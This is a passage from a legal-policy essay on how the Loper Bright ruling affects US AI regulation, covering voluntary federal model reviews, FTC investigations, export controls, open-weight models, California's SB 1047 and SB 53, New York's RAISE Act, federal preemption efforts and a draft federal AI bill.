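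One target was an Endangered Species Act regulation that defines "harm" to an animal to include serious damage to its habitat. The Supreme Court had used Chevron to uphold it in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), and Roberts had said that such holdings would stand. According to Mulvey, writing in July 2026, the administration had argued in a recent final rule that Sweet Home allows more than one reading of the statute. If that is right, the 1995 Court approved the old definition without requiring it, and an agency may replace it. Courts haven't yet agreed whether such a precedent protects only the regulation or also the reading of the statute behind it.

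This strategy is riskier than it used to be. Under Chevron, an agency could loosen a rule and a later administration could tighten it again. Now a court decides which reading of the statute is best. If it agrees with the deregulators, the next administration is bound by that reading, and if it disagrees, the repeal fails. Agencies had issued few binding rules about AI, so there has been little to repeal this way.

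### Voluntary commitments and unpublished tests

The White House has since built AI oversight that looks much like the soft law Thierer predicted. Under a framework it introduced in 2026, developers can submit new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and officials test the models' cyber capabilities against classified benchmarks. The White House described the framework to staff from leading AI companies at a meeting and doesn't plan to publish it, according to an Axios report that Techdirt quoted.

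On 29 September 2026, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?* In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

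It remains unclear how voluntary this is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, treated the unpublished framework as licensing in practice and asked which models it covers and who may see it. According to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, a nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime." The watchdog has not asked the court to decide whether the government may run such a system.

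Thierer described this style of government well, but Loper Bright probably didn't cause it. The Biden White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, when Chevron was still in force. Chevron also wouldn't have given the government an obvious way to make the new reviews compulsory, because deference helps an agency only when it has an unclear provision to interpret, and no federal statute sets up a general system for approving AI models before release. An administration that revoked its predecessor's reporting duty may also prefer to deal with companies informally.

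### The FTC investigates AI companies

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

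Slaughter predicted regulation through enforcement, and an agency that can affect the design of AI models without writing a rule roughly fits that prediction. But the FTC worked this way long before 2024, because the procedures Congress attached to its rulemaking power in 1975 are slow and individual cases are usually quicker. It brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in December 2023, six months before Loper Bright. The 2026 investigation has not produced a case against either developer, so it is too early to say that enforcement has replaced rules.

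Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) note in *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to their textbook, that the Supreme Court has overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that protected FTC commissioners from being fired over policy disagreements. This more recent decision may matter more here, because the president now has much more control over whom the FTC investigates.

The investigation could also give the voluntary commitments some force. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and then skips it may have deceived its customers, and the FTC has long brought cases against companies that break their published privacy promises. The FTC would hardly need deference in such a case, since a false promise is close to the ordinary meaning of "deceptive." It would have a harder time arguing that releasing a model with weak safeguards is "unfair" when the company had promised nothing.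 If the company contested that claim in court, a judge would have to decide how the statute's 1938 wording applies to an AI model.

### Export controls and open-weight models

The Commerce Department has made the most ambitious use of existing law, through its power to control exports. In January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended, the department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, again without a court ruling.

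The government later sent a letter applying export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The relevant statute allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that giving someone access to a model is an "export." A foreign customer who types questions into a model running in the United States never receives a copy of it. Under Chevron, the government could have asked a court to accept a reasonable definition of "export."

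Loper Bright may have little effect on export controls, which are among the strongest federal powers over AI. The Supreme Court based its decision on section 706 of the APA, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's work under the act from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A company could still claim that officials had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside their powers, but those claims are harder to win.

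Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to regulate. Jack Thorlin, who teaches law at the University of Arkansas, argued in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating them. His article appeared on the national security site Just Security in September 2026.

An agency would have a narrow path to requiring developers to get a license before publishing weights. It would need a statute that clearly gave it that power, both to satisfy the best-reading test and because the major questions doctrine might apply. Export regulations make an exception for software that is already widely available. That exception, which might help even Anthropic according to the Harvard essay, fits a freely downloadable model much better. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem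 that deference to agencies would not solve. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights count as speech, and advised building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

The White House's voluntary review doesn't fill the gap. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objected that it apparently excludes open-weight models, including capable Chinese ones that many American startups use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, was more hopeful about existing law. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but Khawam thought export controls could still work if the government applied them at the right chokepoints.

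## Did the ruling strengthen the case for statutes such as SB 1047?

Loper Bright had almost no direct effect on SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models. The ruling is about how courts read federal statutes that federal agencies administer, and SB 1047 was a state bill that would have created a state regulator. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that Chevron had "little to no bearing" on the bill. The ruling did help the bill's supporters slightly and indirectly, by weakening the claim that existing federal law could deal with AI.

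### SB 1047 in early July 2024

The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee passed it on 2 July, four days after the ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024). The 3 July version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered any model made by training a covered model further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

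Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests the model would have to pass. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill prohibited release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

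Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, certify each year under penalty of perjury that they were complying, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a later violation.

The bill's new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have had limited power to make binding rules. It would have collected developers' protocols and certifications, published summaries, advised the attorney general and issued guidance that developers had to consider but not necessarily follow. Its main power to make binding rules was over the definition of a "covered model," which it had to update by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It could change the computing thresholds but not the $100 million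 floor. Only the legislature could change the floor, according to *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

When the attorney general sued, judges and juries would therefore have decided what "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable safeguards" meant. The bill required the division to draft model jury instructions. Ball warned that if the bill passed, Californians would rediscover that the word "reasonable" is "bigger than it looks."

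### California courts already read statutes for themselves

If a company had challenged the division in a California court, the judges would have applied a rule much like *Loper Bright*'s, which dates from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha kept musical instruments in a California warehouse and gave some away as promotional gifts. It disputed the tax on gifts sent to people in other states. The tax board relied on a short published summary of its own lawyers' opinion. An appeals court treated the summary as decisive, but the state's high court reversed. It held that judges must "independently judge the text of the statute," and that an agency's reading is one of several tools for doing so. The opinion drew on *Skidmore*, as Chief Justice Roberts later did in *Loper Bright*.

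Yamaha sets a different test for rules an agency makes under lawmaking power delegated by the legislature. The court checks only that the rule falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute's purpose. The division's yearly computing thresholds would have been rules of this kind, so a developer who challenged a threshold merely for being too low would probably have lost.

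The developer would have had a better chance in court if the division had started defining covered models by test scores. California judges decide for themselves how far a delegation extends, and the July text was unclear on this point. One section allowed the division to set only amounts of computing power. Another required it to update the definition to cover the models posing the greatest risk.

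One of Ball's readers asked whether the federal ruling might make state judges less deferential to agencies. California courts already deferred little. They still gave unusual deference to the state's Public Utilities Commission, but the California Supreme Court ended that in August 2025, in a case about how much utilities must pay for power that their customers generate. The decision was unanimous, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential” Standard For Review* (2025).

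### Is existing law enough?

People who oppose new AI statutes often argue that existing law already covers the harms. Mowshowitz replied that much of this law was now in question where it depended on extending an agency's authority to something Congress had not foreseen. After the ruling, California legislators therefore had a better answer to lobbyists who told them to leave AI to the federal government.

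The ruling strengthened the case for statutes such as SB 1047 only slightly. Courts apply the law of negligence, fraud and most crimes without deferring to any agency, so the ruling didn't affect those laws. The objection that existing law was enough was also already weak against SB 1047, because federal agencies weren't handling the problem it addressed even under Chevron. The bill would have made developers guard against catastrophes before they trained a general-purpose model, and no federal statute clearly gave any agency the job of requiring this. President Biden's reporting duty came closest, but it made companies describe their safety practices without requiring any particular safeguard.

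The argument also supports a federal statute at least as well as a state one. A state has a reason to go first if Congress won't act, but Congress was failing to pass AI laws well before Loper Bright.

A gap in the law does not show that a particular bill fills it well, and some of SB 1047's weaknesses had nothing to do with deference. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the version the Senate passed in May covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. Later versions dropped that test and added the $100 million floor. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations might eventually cost less than $100 million and not be covered.

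### Writing a statute for the new test

The ruling matters more to people drafting a federal AI law. Bullock described two ways for Congress to protect an agency's decisions. It can restore Chevron deference for particular provisions by telling courts to defer to a named agency's reasonable reading of them, or it can explicitly give the agency discretion, for example to define a term. Bullock expected an explicit grant of discretion to be less controversial, because conservative and liberal judges both accept that Congress may let agencies choose among policies. An instruction to defer has the advantage of also covering ambiguities in those provisions that nobody noticed while drafting, but it would be vulnerable if the Supreme Court adopted Justice Thomas's view that such deference is unconstitutional.

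To see what an open grant does, suppose Congress passed this clause:

> A developer shall publish a safety plan before releasing a frontier model.

Suppose a statute regulates "frontier models" but doesn't say who defines the term. The Department of Commerce issues a rule that it covers every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company sues because its model is above that line but performs only about as well as the leading models did two years earlier. Under Chevron, a judge could have called the term ambiguous and accepted the department's number as reasonable. Now the judge has to decide what "frontier model" means, and the company has a good argument that a model two years behind isn't at the frontier. The department could reply that its power to enforce the statute implies a power to define the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* expects arguments of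 this kind to succeed less often than Chevron arguments did.

Now suppose that Congress had added a sentence:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall define "frontier model" by regulation, and may revise the definition, so that it covers the general-purpose models most likely to endanger public safety.

The judge would ask whether the rule stays within that grant and whether the department gave sensible reasons for it. If tests had shown that models of this size could help an amateur make a weapon, the department would probably win. It would still lose if it tried to regulate a spam filter, because that isn't a general-purpose model.

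The added sentence has to be broad enough to last. If it let the Secretary set only a threshold for the number of operations, the department couldn't switch to measuring capabilities when someone found a way to train dangerous models with fewer operations. But if the grant is very broad, a court might call the definition of "frontier model" a major question and demand clearer authorization. The Constitution also requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates rulemaking power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect it to become stricter. The example mentions public safety partly to supply such a principle.

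The Center for AI Policy had already drafted a model bill, and it recommended section 6(g) to anyone who wanted to expressly delegate authority to an AI safety regulator. Section 6 as a whole would let the regulator change all of the statute's technical definitions by regulation, because the Center thought today's definitions might be outdated within two years.

That model bill also shows what might go wrong if Congress responded to the ruling by granting agencies too much power, as Mowshowitz feared. The bill would require separate permits for the hardware, training, weights and deployment of high-concern systems. The regulator would score each application under criteria it wrote itself, including the applicant's reputation. In *RTFB*, his review of the bill that spring, before the ruling, Mowshowitz liked many of the questions it would ask developers but objected that a company could follow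 every rule and still be refused a permit. He thought officials might use this discretion to favor insiders or punish someone they disliked.

Loper Bright makes it more important for statutes to grant agencies authority explicitly, but those grants can be narrow. SB 1047 let its regulator change a threshold and kept most of the duties in the statute, and Congress could do the same. The danger Mowshowitz described is greatest when legislators can't tell which words will be disputed, as will often happen with AI, because they may then delegate everything to be safe.

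### From the veto to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In August 2024, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped the Frontier Model Division after objections from industry, and the final text made the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for updating the thresholds. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That objection did not depend on how much courts defer to agencies.

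Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It mainly requires developers to write and publish safety protocols. Every frontier developer already had protocols of this kind, according to Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). SB 53 also delegates less than SB 1047 would have. The Center for Data Innovation noted that SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment of its definition, whereas the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change its thresholds. California's legislature therefore has to pass another law to update the definition.

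New York chose to delegate more. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to make it more like California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If a company claims that one of those rules goes beyond the act, New York's own law on judicial review of agencies will govern the dispute.

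### Federal agencies against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against what it called a patchwork of excessive state regulation. The order can't preempt state law by itself, as Bullock stressed, but it directs federal officials to find ways to do so. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state standards, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain which state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

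Loper Bright helps the states here. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it the power. The FCC would have to find that power in the Communications Act, which lets it regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't a telecommunications service. Bullock wrote that courts are much less likely to accept creative readings of old statutes now that Chevron deference is gone and the major questions doctrine exists. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quoted, called the FCC route "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

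The difference is limited, because even while Chevron was in force, the Supreme Court said in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that it did not defer to an agency's mere conclusion that state law was preempted. The FCC did lose the chance of deference on the earlier question of whether it has any power over AI.

The Federal Trade Commission's task looks just as hard. The order's main target was a Colorado law that requires reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." The administration argued that such laws force AI systems to produce false results, which would deceive consumers. Bullock thought the Colorado law was bad but found this theory implausible. The law covers only discrimination that is already unlawful, and it does not appear to require false outputs. A judge looking for the best reading of "deceptive" would have little reason to adopt the administration's reading.

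The order's threat to withhold money may work better, and Loper Bright offers the states less help against it. The order directed officials to look for grants they could deny to states with disfavored AI laws, starting with a $42.45 billion broadband program. Congress exempted decisions under that program from the APA, the law Loper Bright rests on, and courts can overturn them only for something like fraud or misconduct. States could still argue that the administration had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Bullock thought that they had at least a decent chance but that the risk of losing the money for years might discourage some from legislating.

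The federal campaign to preempt state AI laws has so far not removed the main ones on frontier models. In December 2025 nearly two dozen attorneys general, two of them Republicans, warned the FCC that courts would strike down any attempt at preemption, according to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). In March, Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) still called success "far from certain." New York then finalized the RAISE Act. By June, OpenAI was proposing that Congress copy SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress has much clearer authority to preempt than the FCC does, and Loper Bright does not prevent Congress from using it.

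### Who would interpret a federal AI law?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report accidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It could also preempt state laws on frontier developers, although DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that it would spare state laws of general applicability.

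The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would run the system. It would test models, administer audits and write voluntary standards, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. But it could only suggest updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer," the Cato Institute reported. Congress would keep the power to change them, much as California's legislature did in SB 53. This leaves companies less to challenge under Loper Bright, but the definitions will soon be outdated if Congress doesn't update them. If the center tried to stretch them in the meantime, it would be in the same position as the Commerce Department under the silent clause.

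Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also let the government halt a model's deployment, but developers would decide first whether to deploy a risky model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, credited the bill for the power to halt but was uneasy about leaving the first decision to companies with a strong incentive to release their models. If a company challenged a halt in court, a judge would normally decide how far the government's power extends.
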